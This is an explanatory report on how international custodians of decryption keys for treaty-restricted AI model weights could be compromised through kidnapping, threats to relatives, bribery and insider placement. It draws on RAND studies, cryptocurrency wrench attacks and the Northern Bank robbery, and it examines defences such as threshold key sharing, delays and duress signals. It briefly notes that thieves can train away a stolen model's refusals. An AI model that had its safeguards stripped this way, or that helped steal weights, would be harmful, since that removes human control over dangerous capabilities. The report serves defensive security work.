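# Coercion, bribery and insider compromise of international AI key custodians

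## What an international key custodian would hold, and how it could be compromised

An international AI key custodian is a proposed body that would hold the decryption keys for AI models whose use a treaty restricts. The encrypted models could stay in data centres around the world, but nobody could run one until the custodian released or applied its key. States that distrust one another might accept this arrangement because none of them would control the keys alone. However, it would concentrate risk in the custodian. Good modern encryption is practically unbreakable, so a government or criminal group that wanted a restricted model would target the people who hold the keys, their families, or the institution that employs them.

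No international custodian of AI keys exists. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs. They wrote that the political will for it was still missing. Evidence about how a custodian might fail therefore has to come from institutions that guard comparable secrets, such as banks, cryptocurrency firms, nuclear forces and the small group that keeps the internet's root key.

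### Weights, keys and shares

The custodian would be guarding a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, stored in files that can run to terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains that thieves would want the weights in particular because they carry the result of everything that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas a thief could run a stolen model for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, roughly 750 words.

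Encryption at rest means that the weights file is stored in scrambled form. A decryption key, typically a random 256-bit number, turns it back into usable weights. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which describes an encrypted file format for language models, sets the usual standard that someone who can freely copy and analyse the whole file should still recover nothing meaningful without the key. This protection stops when the model runs, because the chips have to work on decrypted weights. RAND recommended protecting them at that stage with confidential computing, in which the processor isolates the data it is working on from the rest of the machine. In mid-2024 RAND judged the technique promising but not ready for production.

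A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it without revealing it. For a weights file that is terabytes in size, the module would usually unlock a second, working key, which would decrypt the weights on the machine that runs them. An insider who cannot read the key inside the module may still be able to make the module use it, so the custodian has to control permission to use the key as tightly as the key itself. RAND rated physical attacks on such hardware as difficult but within the reach of skilled state services.

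The custodian could split the key to avoid relying on any one person or device. The standard method, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, divides a secret into n key shares. Any k of them restore the secret, and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. This rule is called a k-of-n threshold.

In the two-of-three case, the secret can be split using a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The custodian picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x, which crosses the vertical axis at the secret. Each of the three key holders receives one of the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out where it crosses the axis. The first and second holders calculate the slope as 15 − 11 = 4, then subtract it from 11 to get 7. A single holder can draw a line from her point to any value on the axis, so she cannot tell which value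 is the secret.

Real systems do this arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so one share gives its holder no information about the secret. To require k shares rather than two, they replace the line with a polynomial curve of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine.

### How far existing proposals go

The closest things to a plan for a custodian come from research on how states could verify an AI agreement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered confining a model's weights to the data centre where it was trained, or to a few others, so that a monitoring party would know where every copy runs. They thought this feasible within one to five years, provided that security held against insiders from the country operating the data centre, and they suggested international collaboration on security.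 In a variant, developers encrypt the weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them. The private key is stored in the chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubted it would survive a physical attack without substantial hardening. They also described splitting the weights between two data centres so that neither can run the model alone.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, proposed small computing clusters that rival states would secure jointly and use to check each other's declarations. They were wary of verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggested requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes tamper-proof devices attached to AI chips that could encrypt weights before they leave the device. The power to set and change the devices' rules could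 belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, and would itself be worth stealing.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contains the most direct proposal for key custody, which it calls model locking. Chips would encrypt weights during training, and a central or multilateral body would issue the decryption keys after assessing the model's risks. That body could be, for example, a treaty organisation, a national regulator or a consortium of safety evaluators, and the scheme could require several parties to authorise a release together. The paper acknowledges that locking would not stop the laboratory that trained the model from misusing it internally. It does not specify how the key issuer would protect its keys and staff. On the engineering side, *CryptoTensors* likewise treats protection of the key service as out of scope and assumes the service is trustworthy.

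### What an attacker would have to collect

To run a restricted model, an attacker needs the encrypted file, the use of its key, enough suitable hardware, and some knowledge of the model's architecture. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought an attacker could partly infer it from them.

How useful the key is to an attacker depends on what the attacker already has. A criminal gang that extorts a key may have neither the file nor the chips, and would need a buyer who does. A government with the data centre on its territory could seize both in an afternoon and would then lack only the key, so the custodian's most dangerous adversaries may be parties to the treaty. The developer that trained the model would also lack only the key if it had kept an encrypted copy.

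Someone who copies the encrypted file this year can wait five years for a key holder to become easier to compromise. Even if the custodian re-encrypts the official copy under a new key in the meantime, the old key will still decrypt the stolen copy, so retired keys need either the same protection as current ones or verified destruction.

A key is also easier to move than the weights. Terabytes of weights are slow to copy, and defenders can watch for the traffic, whereas a 256-bit key fits on a slip of paper. RAND observed that many experts think a full set of weights could not feasibly be leaked through stray signals such as a machine's power use or radio emissions, but a key that decrypts the weights is small enough to leak that way. An attacker may also be able to bypass the custodian by stealing the decrypted weights from a site that runs the model lawfully.

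### Disclosure, denial and misuse

A custodian that splits a key into n shares and requires k of them to use it can fail in two ways. In a disclosure failure, an attacker gains the use of at least k shares and can therefore use the key. In a denial failure, an attacker or an accident removes n − k + 1 shares, and nobody can use the key. With two-of-three sharing, two corrupted holders are enough to cause a disclosure failure, and a denial failure occurs if two holders die or go missing. For a given n, a higher k makes disclosure harder and denial easier.

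Authorised misuse occurs when the legitimate holders follow the correct procedure but release a key for a purpose the treaty forbids, perhaps because someone has forged the safety assessment or because the custodian's leadership has changed sides. Every share stays with its proper holder, and the logs would look normal. Splitting the key gives little protection, since the people who meet the threshold believe they are doing their jobs.

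Measures that protect keys from compromise can increase the risk of losing access to a model. For its highest security level, RAND listed a policy of irrecoverable keys, with no alternative access or retrieval system, and ranked security well above availability. A company might accept that risk for its own model, but if a custodian acting for many states lost the keys, it would have to explain to all of them why the model was permanently unusable. Replacing the model would mean training it again, and that might be prohibited under an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, which bans training runs above 10^24 operations.

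Disclosure is worse, because decrypted weights can be copied without limit and cancelling the key afterwards does nothing to the copies. A bank that loses money, by contrast, can often freeze accounts, reverse transfers and claim on insurance. Cryptocurrency thefts are harder to undo, but the direct loss is still limited to the sum stolen. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, pointed out that Mistral AI released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed to evade control by any one party, and that use on private machines is hard to monitor. That release was deliberate, but a thief could use the same channel. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

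In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the lead author of the RAND report argued that a stolen model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after better models appear. A thief can also train away its built-in refusals and run it where no company is watching. Nevo accepted that newer models soon overtake a stolen one in economic competition between states, but a treaty would presumably restrict models because of the risk of misuse.

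### Five routes, and two cases that test them

An attacker can coerce a key holder by threatening to harm them or others, or bribe them by offering a benefit for a breach of duty. An intelligence service can recruit someone already on the custodian's staff into a lasting secret relationship, or infiltrate the staff with someone who already works for the service. In an institutional compromise, the attacker bypasses individual key holders by controlling the custodian's systems, suppliers, premises or leadership.

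One case can involve bribery, coercion and recruitment, because the first two describe why a person commits a particular act and recruitment describes the relationship in which the acts take place. Suppose a new acquaintance offers to pay off an official's heavy debts. If he asks for nothing in return, this is not yet bribery, though the custodian would want to know about it. It becomes bribery when he asks for a copy of the duty roster as thanks and she supplies it. If she refuses his next request and he threatens to report what she has already accepted, he is coercing her. If he works for an intelligence service and keeps the relationship going, he is also recruiting her.

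RAND reported that attackers often create their own leverage by persuading someone to commit a small illegitimate act and then threatening to expose it. How a case is labelled still matters to a defender because the remedy changes as the case develops. Financial checks might catch an official's debt early on, but once she has been threatened, she needs a way to confess that will harm her less than obeying.

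A government might order one of its own nationals, an honest official at the custodian, to hand over her share. The order is coercion if refusal would bring prosecution, the loss of her career or trouble for her relatives, whether or not anyone voices the threat. If she was working for that government's intelligence service before she joined the custodian, the order merely makes use of an existing infiltration. The case is harder to classify if she obeys willingly because she thinks her government is entitled to ask. It still makes sense to call the order coercion, since states rarely leave their nationals free to refuse, but the custodian should not count on her to give a duress signal, the covert sign that a key holder is acting under threat, because she does not feel threatened.

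An order to one official compromises an individual key holder, not the institution. If a country gave the same order to all its citizens on the staff, that would be a correlated compromise, in which several key holders are compromised through a shared cause. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret, but RAND warned that organisations will have a significantly harder time where intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. This matters as much for a custodian's choice of host country as for its choice of staff.

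### How strong an attacker to expect

RAND's 2024 report also provides the most widely applicable scale for rating attackers. It defines five levels of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation.

| Level | People and time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
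| OC2 | One broadly capable specialist, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | $1 million | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with mixed skills, including human intelligence, one year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
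| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

The leading states can mount OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, so a custodian should treat that level of threat as routine. Keys to models that governments regard as strategically decisive could plausibly attract OC5 operations. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach the security level meant to withstand OC5 operations.

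The RAND report lists 38 ways to steal weights, five of them under human intelligence. "Bribes and cooperation" covers payment and persuasion, including bribes that the recipient never recognises because they are disguised as fees for harmless services. Extortion covers threats of physical, legal or financial harm to targets, their friends or their families. Candidate placement, which corresponds to infiltration, means training people before they apply for sensitive posts. The other two, organisational leverage and organisationally approved access, target the institution through investors, grants or its executives. RAND stressed that attackers can lie about who they are. A person who would never help a foreign government may help someone who appears to share her worries about AI, and the deception also lowers the attacker's risk if she reports the approach.

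RAND interviewed 32 experts, of whom only two specialised in insider threats. Their estimates of how feasible human-intelligence methods were varied widely, much more than their estimates for ordinary hacking, but they generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation that shows why. If a company is 98 percent confident in each of 50 employees and lets them all read the weights, the chance that at least one leaks them is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. This assumes that the employees decide independently. A threshold rule would greatly reduce the risk, because one disloyal person would no longer be enough, but only to the extent that the key holders also decide independently.

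In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the framework's five attacker levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. It drew on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts and listed 44 methods of attack, adding seduction, former employees and coaxing secrets out of people in conversation to the human-intelligence category. The participants consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. Their ranking does not carry over directly to keys, because it concerned know-how, which people hold in their heads and share in ordinary conversation.

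A key is small, like know-how, but an organisation can lock it away, as it can model weights. If the key stays inside a hardware security module, employees never learn it and so can't let it slip in conversation. But they do know who the other key holders are, where they live, when they travel and how the custodian checks a request. An attacker would need this information to plan a kidnapping or a bribe.

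## Kidnapping, threats to families and other coercion of key holders

The fullest record of criminals coercing people who hold keys comes from cryptocurrency. Criminals can force an owner who keeps the private key, the secret number that authorises payments, to transfer the whole sum in minutes. Olejnik points out in *Physical attacks on crypto holders* that these transfers don't go through a bank, so thieves can use violence where they would otherwise need to hack. People in the trade call these crimes wrench attacks, after a web comic in which attackers use a five-dollar wrench instead of a code-breaking computer.

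### Attacks on cryptocurrency holders

Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024) made the first comprehensive study of wrench attacks, in *Investigating Wrench Attacks*. Using English and French criminal law, they defined these as attacks in which someone uses or threatens force against a person to take cryptocurrency or the means of accessing it. They interviewed 10 victims and experts, who described 11 attacks, and searched 37 online forums, where they found only three accounts by victims. They also collected 146 news articles, nearly all from a list covering December 2014 to October 2023, and identified 105 incidents in them that met their definition.

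Of those 105 attacks, 70 succeeded, 29 failed, and six had outcomes that were unclear from the reports. Burglaries were the most common (38), followed by kidnappings (24) and robberies (23). In 30 cases the attackers demanded a key, a password or a storage device. Corrupt police officers took part in five, and in three others the attackers broke into cryptocurrency firms and assaulted the employees. Victims with long experience and good security habits fared no better than novices.

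The success rate is uncertain because it is based on news reports. A victim who pays may tell nobody, and newspapers may never report a failed attack. Of the 11 attacks described in the interviews, victims had reported only two to the police. Some feared that a report would mark them as owners of cryptocurrency and attract more criminals, and others doubted that the police would take them seriously. A custodian should expect the same reluctance from an official who fears that she will lose her job or put her children in more danger if she reports a threat.

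The sample also consists mostly of people defending their own money. An official at a custodian would lose none of her own money by giving up a key share, so she might give in sooner than an owner would, even if the model matters a great deal to the world.

### The 2026 counts and why they differ

Attacks have increased since Ordekian and colleagues collected their data, especially in France. The interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, reported 77 cases there in the first half of 2026, compared with 45 in all of 2025. According to Coinlive (2026), French organised crime prosecutors, who use a different count, recorded 18 kidnappings and unlawful detentions linked to cryptocurrency in 2024, 67 in 2025 and 47 in 2026 by the time of the article.

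Two companies' worldwide counts are lower than the French state's count for France alone. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, documented 46 attempts by late June 2026. CertiK, a security auditor, found 52 cases in the first half of the year, up from 39 in the same months of 2025, according to The Record's *'Wrench' attacks against crypto holders appear to be on the rise* (2026).

| Who counted | What they counted | Where and when | Cases |
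|---|---|---|---|
| French interior minister | Violent incidents linked to cryptocurrency | France, first half of 2026 | 77 |
| French organised-crime prosecutors | Kidnappings and unlawful detentions | France, part of 2026 | 47 |
| Chainalysis | Publicly known incidents | France, to mid-2026 | 30 |
| Chainalysis | Attempted thefts | Worldwide, to late June 2026 | 46 |
| CertiK | Incidents of physical coercion | Worldwide, first half of 2026 | 52 |

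Most of the gap probably exists because officials have access to police files, while the companies work largely from public reports and both warn that they miss cases. The categories also differ. The minister's figure covers violent incidents in general, so it should be larger than a count of kidnappings. But the prosecutors' total for 2025 was higher, so the two offices must be applying different rules. A police intelligence memo described in CoinGeek's *Rise in wrench attacks tied to foreign networks* (2026) gave a third official figure of about 40 kidnappings and hostage-takings between July 2023 and the end of 2025. Combining one office's 2025 figure with another's 2026 figure could therefore produce a misleading trend. The number rises in every series that allows a comparison over equal periods.

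Estimates of the money taken vary for a similar reason. Chainalysis put the amount taken in the first half of 2026 at about $30 million, or $107 million including unpaid ransoms and blocked or reversed transfers. CertiK's figure of $124 million also includes assets that may have been frozen.

Of the 46 attempts in Chainalysis's count, 12 (26 percent) led to payment, down from 49 percent in 2025 and 67 percent in 2024, according to The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). Chainalysis attributes the fall to a wave of less discriminating attacks in France, which has replaced the better-researched attacks of earlier years. So far, attackers have kept trying despite the lower success rate.

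### Relatives as the way in

Chainalysis also found that attackers went after a relative or acquaintance instead of the holder in 25 to 30 percent of cases by early 2026, up from almost none in 2021. In France the share was over 40 percent. CertiK's explanation, as quoted by The Record, is that relatives, drivers and assistants tend to have more predictable routines and less security training than the holder.

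These percentages probably understate how often relatives are in danger, since family members tied up alongside the holder may not be counted as targets. Loupia's *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto* (2026) reports one such case near Le Mans in January, when five men held a couple and their three children for 40 minutes to get an access code. In April, according to The Block, armed intruders in north-west France bound a mother, her two children and two grandparents for hours and forced a transfer of roughly $820,000. Criminals can be victims too. DSHR's Blog's *Wrench Attacks* (2026) recounts how six masked men rammed a Lamborghini and dragged out Veer Chetal's parents to make him hand over his share of stolen cryptocurrency.

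Attackers first have to learn whom to threaten and where to find them. Chainalysis thinks the most likely cause of the wave of attacks in France is a tax official who allegedly stole and sold files on wealthy holders in 2024, with their names, addresses, phone numbers and holdings. The attacks rose from about 1.9 a month in 2025 to 4.6 a month in the first half of 2026, after the authorities made that case public and a tax-reporting firm disclosed a breach affecting some 50,000 users. A custodian's personnel and vetting files would hold much the same information about its key holders, and their relatives' names, so it would have to guard those files almost as closely as the key shares.

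An international body would also have to protect its officials' relatives, whom it does not employ. The Boston Globe's *France is tackling a crypto kidnapping wave denting its image* reports that France offered cryptocurrency entrepreneurs and their families briefings by elite police units, home security checks and priority access to emergency services. An international body has no police force of its own, so it would need such protection from its host states and from the countries where its officials' parents and adult children live.

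### The Northern Bank robbery

In 2004 a gang in Belfast used threats to families to defeat a two-person rule at the Northern Bank's cash centre. Each shift had a managerial and a supervisory key holder, evidently so that nobody would open the vault alone. On Monday 20 December the managerial key holder was Kevin McMullan, and the supervisory one was his junior colleague Chris Ward.

Crime+Investigation's *Northern Bank robbery* describes how the gang went to both men's homes the night before. Masked men arrived at Ward's house at 10 p.m., took his parents, his brother and his brother's girlfriend hostage, and drove Ward to McMullan's house. Others had already got in there by posing as police officers and had tied up McMullan and his wife, Karen. At 11:30 they took her to another place and kept her blindfolded there for more than 24 hours.

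In The Irish Times' *Northern Bank man tells of ordeal*, Ward said the gang questioned McMullan at length about the bank's security procedures, gave each of them a mobile phone and told them to go to work as normal at midday. According to the Irish Examiner's *Northern Bank staff sent home ahead of robbery, court hears*, McMullan later testified that he sent staff home early so the two of them could empty the vault. At about six o'clock, as a trial run, Ward walked out with around £1 million in a bag and handed it to a gang member in the street. The robbers never entered the building. Over the next two hours the officials loaded the rest of the £26.5 million onto trolleys and took it out to a van, which made two trips.

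A two-person rule works because each person can notice and report a wrong act by the other. Here each man knew what the other was doing but had a strong reason to keep quiet. According to Associated Press' *$42 Million Bank Robbery in Northern Ireland*, the gang had threatened to kill both men's families if either man refused or raised an alarm, so the life of McMullan's wife depended on Ward's conduct as well as McMullan's. The bank had a confidential helpline for such emergencies, but Ward said that anyone who rang it would have lost his family.

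The gang also had to know which two people would hold the keys that Monday. Prosecutors later charged Ward with the robbery and alleged that he had changed the rota to put himself on duty. He denied it and was acquitted after the prosecution offered no further evidence, according to 4NI's *Northern Bank trial collapses*. His lawyer had argued that the bank's security contractor failed to control who entered and left the building, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Bank had security failures, trial told*. The police named the Provisional IRA, the Irish republican paramilitary group, as chief suspect. The Irish Times' *IRA emerged as chief suspect in #26.5m Northern Bank robbery* reports that the IRA denied involvement and that Sinn Féin, the party linked to it, rejected the Irish government's claim that its leaders must have known. A duty roster for AI key custodians would be just as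 useful to an attacker, however the gang learned the bank's rota.

Robberies of this kind are called tiger kidnappings. McCloskey (2010), in *The Queen v Michael Patrick Clarke and Stephen Paul McStravick*, applied the term to another case in Northern Ireland. With a threshold of two, the gang needed to control two households for a day. A threshold of five, with the holders in five countries, would require five simultaneous operations, all undetected until every one had succeeded. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of going undetected, two would both succeed 64 percent of the time, while five would all succeed only 33 percent of the time. This protection disappears if the five holders stay in the same hotel before a key ceremony.

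### Pressure on international officials

Governments can threaten an official without sending anyone to her house. The evidence that they threaten senior international officials this way is weaker than the evidence about robbers, because it concerns private conversations that the parties describe differently.

In May 2024 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Yossi Cohen, while head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, had threatened Fatou Bensouda, then chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. According to accounts she had shared with colleagues at the court, he urged her in a series of secret meetings not to investigate alleged crimes in the Palestinian territories, and warned of consequences for her safety and her family's. The newspaper also reported that Mossad had obtained transcripts of secret recordings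 of her husband. The Israeli prime minister's office called the allegations false, and Cohen did not comment. Bensouda opened the investigation in March 2021. The United States had openly pressured her over a different investigation, into the war in Afghanistan, by imposing financial sanctions on her in September 2020. It lifted them in April 2021.

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons. He told the Intercept in 2018 that John Bolton, then a senior US State Department official, had given him 24 hours to resign in 2002 and said that Washington knew where his children lived. Two of his sons were in New York at the time. Bolton gave a different account to the New York Times in 2013, saying that Bustani had lost the post through incompetence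 and that he had offered Bustani a dignified exit if he left voluntarily. Bustani refused to resign, and the United States called a special session of the member states, which dismissed him in April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The following year the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies, ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages.

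By these accounts, neither official gave in, but officials who do give in have good reason to keep quiet about it. Both cases also concern decisions that one person could make, since Bensouda could decline to investigate and Bustani could resign. Splitting a key among seven people does not help if someone coerces a director-general who can appoint the key holders or approve a release on her own. After Bustani refused to resign, the United States could still have him removed by a vote.

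Junior staff are easier to reach. In June 2024 the Houthis, the armed movement that controls Yemen's capital, arrested more than a dozen Yemeni employees of the United Nations, and further waves of arrests followed. A World Food Programme employee died in custody in February 2025. In December 2025 the UN counted 69 of its staff in Houthi detention, some held since 2021. The Houthis accuse the detainees of spying, which the UN denies. UN officials have legal immunity for their official acts, but this has not secured the detainees' release.

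None of these officials held a cryptographic key, but the detentions are directly relevant to custodians. A detained key holder cannot take part in a key ceremony, and a government can arrest a key holder's relatives in their home country even if she lives abroad.

### The defence by inability

A custodian could try to make threats pointless. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer who is unable to concede may be in a stronger position than one who can. Applied to key holders, the argument has three premises:

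1. A coercer threatens a person only if that person could do what the coercer wants.
2. With a threshold of two or more, a key holder acting alone cannot use the key.
3. The coercer knows this.

Nobody therefore has a reason to threaten a single key holder. Ordekian and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard to cryptocurrency owners, a multisignature wallet, which requires several people or devices to approve a payment. A victim could then plausibly say that she cannot pay.

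The first premise is too strong, because attackers may target someone without being sure that the person can comply. Suppose an attacker thinks the victim can comply with probability p, values success at V and puts the total cost of the attack, including the risk of prison, at C. The attack is worth trying whenever pV is greater than C. If the key is worth $100 million to a buyer and the attack costs $1 million, any probability above 1 percent is enough. The French figures fit this account, since attacks multiplied while the success rate fell. In some of the cases that Ordekian and colleagues studied, attackers burgled or kidnapped the owner of a wallet that turned out to be empty.

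A key holder can also comply in part, such as by surrendering her own share, saying when the next ceremony is, or revealing where a colleague lives. An attacker who needs three shares may collect them over several years, unless the custodian replaces the shares in the meantime and makes the old ones useless.

An attacker can cause a denial failure without making any key holder comply. If a key is split into seven shares and five are needed to use it, losing any three makes it unusable. A state that wanted to keep a rival from using a restricted model could arrest three key holders, kill them or frighten them into hiding.

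The second premise, that nobody can comply alone, holds for a key holder acting in isolation, but the Northern Bank gang took both key holders, who together could do everything it asked. The premise can also be false for some individuals. A system administrator who can reset credentials, or a director whose emergency authority replaces two missing approvals, may have the power of several key holders. Attackers would look for such people first, so the custodian has to find them before it can claim that the premise holds.

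The third premise is weak because attackers may not know that a key holder cannot use the key alone. A gang cannot tell whether a victim who says so is lying, and may hurt her to find out. Ordekian and colleagues noted that attackers targeted many victims because of their connection with the cryptocurrency business, assuming they owned some cryptocurrency. The custodian could help by publishing the threshold and letting outsiders watch ceremonies, whether or not it also named its key holders. But a gang that has bought a list of employees may not have read the rules, or may not believe them.

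The defence should therefore work best against a well-informed attacker who wants the key and can reach only one holder. An intelligence service is the attacker most likely to understand the threshold, but also the most likely to be able to reach several holders at once or to be satisfied with preventing the key's use.

### Time locks and delays

In the 1870s, banks found a more convincing way to make their staff unable to open a vault on demand. On the night of 25 January 1876, a gang entered the home of John Whittelsey, cashier of the Northampton National Bank in Massachusetts, tied up the household and forced him to reveal the combinations to the vault. They took more than a million dollars, mostly in securities.

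James Sargent, a lock maker in Rochester, New York, had brought out a practical time lock shortly before. Its clockwork held the vault's bolts in place until a set hour, even if someone entered the correct combination. The Northampton robbery helped persuade banks to buy them. A cashier in Whittelsey's position could not have opened a time-locked vault at night, whatever the robbers did to him, and robbers knew this once the locks were common.

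A time lock does not protect a bank during opening hours, because robbers can hold an official's family overnight and send the official to work in the morning, as the Northern Bank gang did. A delay that starts only when somebody asks to use the key is harder to get around. Ordekian and colleagues found two cases in which victims started a transfer as ordered, but the exchange imposed a 24-hour wait, during which the victims flagged and stopped the payment.

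The delay has to outlast the attackers' hold on their victims. The men near Le Mans stayed for 40 minutes, so a one-day delay would have been more than enough. The Northern Bank gang held Karen McMullan for more than 24 hours, and might have managed a second day. A custodian could reasonably choose a week, since few legitimate uses of a restricted model would be too urgent to wait that long. A gang would then have to guard several households for seven days while employers, schools and neighbours noticed the absences. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (2026), Chainalysis made a similar point about kidnappings, that attackers become more exposed the longer they stay with their victims.

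A hardware security module can enforce a delay if each key holder has a credential that the module checks. But if each holds a piece of the key itself, an attacker who collects k pieces can rebuild the key on his own computer without waiting. Using credentials is safer against coercion, though it makes everyone dependent on the module.

Someone must also be able to cancel a request during the wait. This person should not be one of the people who approved it, since the attackers may still be holding them. But a government that coerced one official with a veto could block every lawful use of the model. To limit this risk, the custodian could let a single official pause a request for a few days but require several to cancel it for good.

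### Duress signals

A delay helps little if nobody knows that anything is wrong. A duress signal might be a harmless-sounding phrase in a phone call, a particular finger on a fingerprint reader, or a panic password that the system appears to accept while silently alerting someone.

Jeremy Clark and Urs Hengartner analysed the last of these in *Panic Passwords* (2008). In the simplest design, the user has one regular password and one panic password. Clark and Hengartner showed that this design fails in most settings if the attacker knows how the system works. A patient attacker can make the victim log in twice with different passwords, one of which must be the real one. He can also demand both passwords and pick one at random, so the victim cannot steer him towards the panic password.

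They proposed several alternatives. One locks the account after a login, so that the attacker cannot try the second password straight away. In another, the real password is a sequence of five words from a dictionary, and any other five words from the same dictionary act as a panic password. The victim can offer a great many panic passwords, and an attacker who demands another one learns nothing from it. Typing errors rarely set off a false alarm, because a misspelt word is usually not in the dictionary.

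Whatever the password design, an attacker who has a copy of the encrypted weights can test any decryption key he is given, because a false key will produce gibberish. He can detect a false share in the same way. In the two-of-three example, where the secret is 7, suppose the first holder gives the point (1, 12) instead of (1, 11). Combined with the second holder's (2, 15), it yields a secret of 9. When 9 does not open the file, the attacker knows that one of the two holders has lied, but not which. If he also has the third share, he can try the other pairs and identify the first holder as the one who lied.

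A waiting period makes it much harder for an attacker to tell whether someone has sent a duress signal. For a week, the system can respond to a request made under duress just as it would to a genuine one, by accepting the credential, showing the same message and starting the same countdown. The attacker learns nothing from the response until the wait is over, and the custodian can use the time to trace the hostages. The custodian should also sometimes refuse genuine requests at the end of the week, for ordinary reasons such as an incomplete safety assessment, so that a refusal does not prove that someone sent a signal.

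The key holder still has to be willing to send a covert signal. Ward knew about the helpline but judged that using it would get his family killed. A covert signal is less dangerous than a telephone call, but the key holder has to trust that the response will be equally discreet and that no colleague is passing information to the gang. She is more likely to take that risk if she has practised the signal and knows how the police will respond.

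### Attackers who can wait

Delays and duress signals both depend on time working against the attacker. A gang has to feed its hostages, hide them and hope that the police do not arrive. French investigators had made about 200 arrests by the middle of 2026, according to The Block. A state that detains a key holder's father on a tax charge does not have these problems. It controls the police and can keep him in prison for years, so a week's delay does not hinder it.

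The delay still gives the custodian a chance to respond if it learns of the threat. It can suspend the official's credential, give her share to someone else and tell the government threatening her that she can no longer help it. This restores the inability argument for her in a form that an intelligence service would understand. The government may still keep her father in prison to influence her successor, particularly if that person comes from the same country.

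An official who expects to be suspended after reporting a threat, with no help for her family, may quietly obey the people threatening her. The custodian could make reporting easier by guaranteeing her salary and a residence permit in the host country, and by getting member states to agree beforehand on how they will respond if one of them detains a relative. That agreement would be hardest to enforce against a powerful member. When the United States sought to remove Bustani as head of the OPCW, only seven states voted to keep him.

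## Bribing key holders

A briber, unlike a kidnapper, needs the key holder's consent, so the offer has to be worth more to her than what she expects to lose by accepting it. Suppose she thinks the custodian has a chance q of catching her, and that she would then lose F in salary, pension and liberty. Suppose also that it would take a sum m to make up for her guilt and for breaking faith with her colleagues. Her price is then

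c = qF + m

and she accepts any offer above it. With a 10 percent chance of losing $1.5 million and a personal cost of $50,000, her price is $200,000.

The formula does not include the model's value. That value limits what a buyer will pay, but a buyer who values the model at $1 billion will still offer the official as little as he thinks she will accept. She could bargain for more, but her position is weak if he can go to a colleague instead. Debts, a grudge or a belief that nobody reads the logs lower her price. Her price depends on her own estimate of q, so an official who wrongly expects to get away with it is as cheap to bribe as one who really would.

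### Two cases from 2025

C&M Software connects smaller Brazilian banks to PIX, the central bank's instant payment system. According to Bitdefender, a stranger approached João Nazareno Roque, an IT worker at C&M, outside a bar in São Paulo in March 2025. The stranger already knew a good deal about Roque's job and offered cash for his login. Roque allegedly sold it for 5,000 reais, about $925, and took another 10,000 to help divert funds, according to Security Affairs' *IT Worker arrested for selling access in $100M PIX cyber heist*. The thieves moved money out of at least six financial institutions in one night, without exploiting any flaw in the software. Police arrested Roque in July. He told them he had sold his credentials, according to The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*.

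TechNadu's *Tragic Fall* puts the loss at about 540 million reais ($100 million), while a Bitdefender report puts it at 800 million ($140 million). Even by the lower estimate, the thieves took 36,000 times what they had paid him. Investigators quickly froze about half the money.

Criminals paid for customer data from Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange. Fortune (2025) reported that the scheme was traced to customer service agents in Indore, India, who worked for TaskUs, an American outsourcing company. The agents typically earned $500 to $700 a month, according to teiss' *Bribery scheme at Indian call center*. Court documents described by BeInCrypto indicate that a photograph of one customer record sold for about $200, or about a third of an agent's monthly wages. The buyers used the data to impersonate Coinbase employees. The breach affected more than 69,000 customers and could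 cost the company up to $400 million.

Some of the details come from customers suing TaskUs, and these details do not fit together well. CryptoNewz's *Coinbase Data Hack Suspect Named* reports that the complaint estimates the bribes at $500,000 or more in total and alleges that one employee took up to 200 pictures on some days. At $200 per picture, she would have earned the whole $500,000 in 13 such days. The low price per record matters more here than the total. Payroll clerks, travel agents and outside contractors at a custodian could sell key holders' addresses and itineraries without touching a key share, and an attacker would need to pay only the lowest price any of them would accept.

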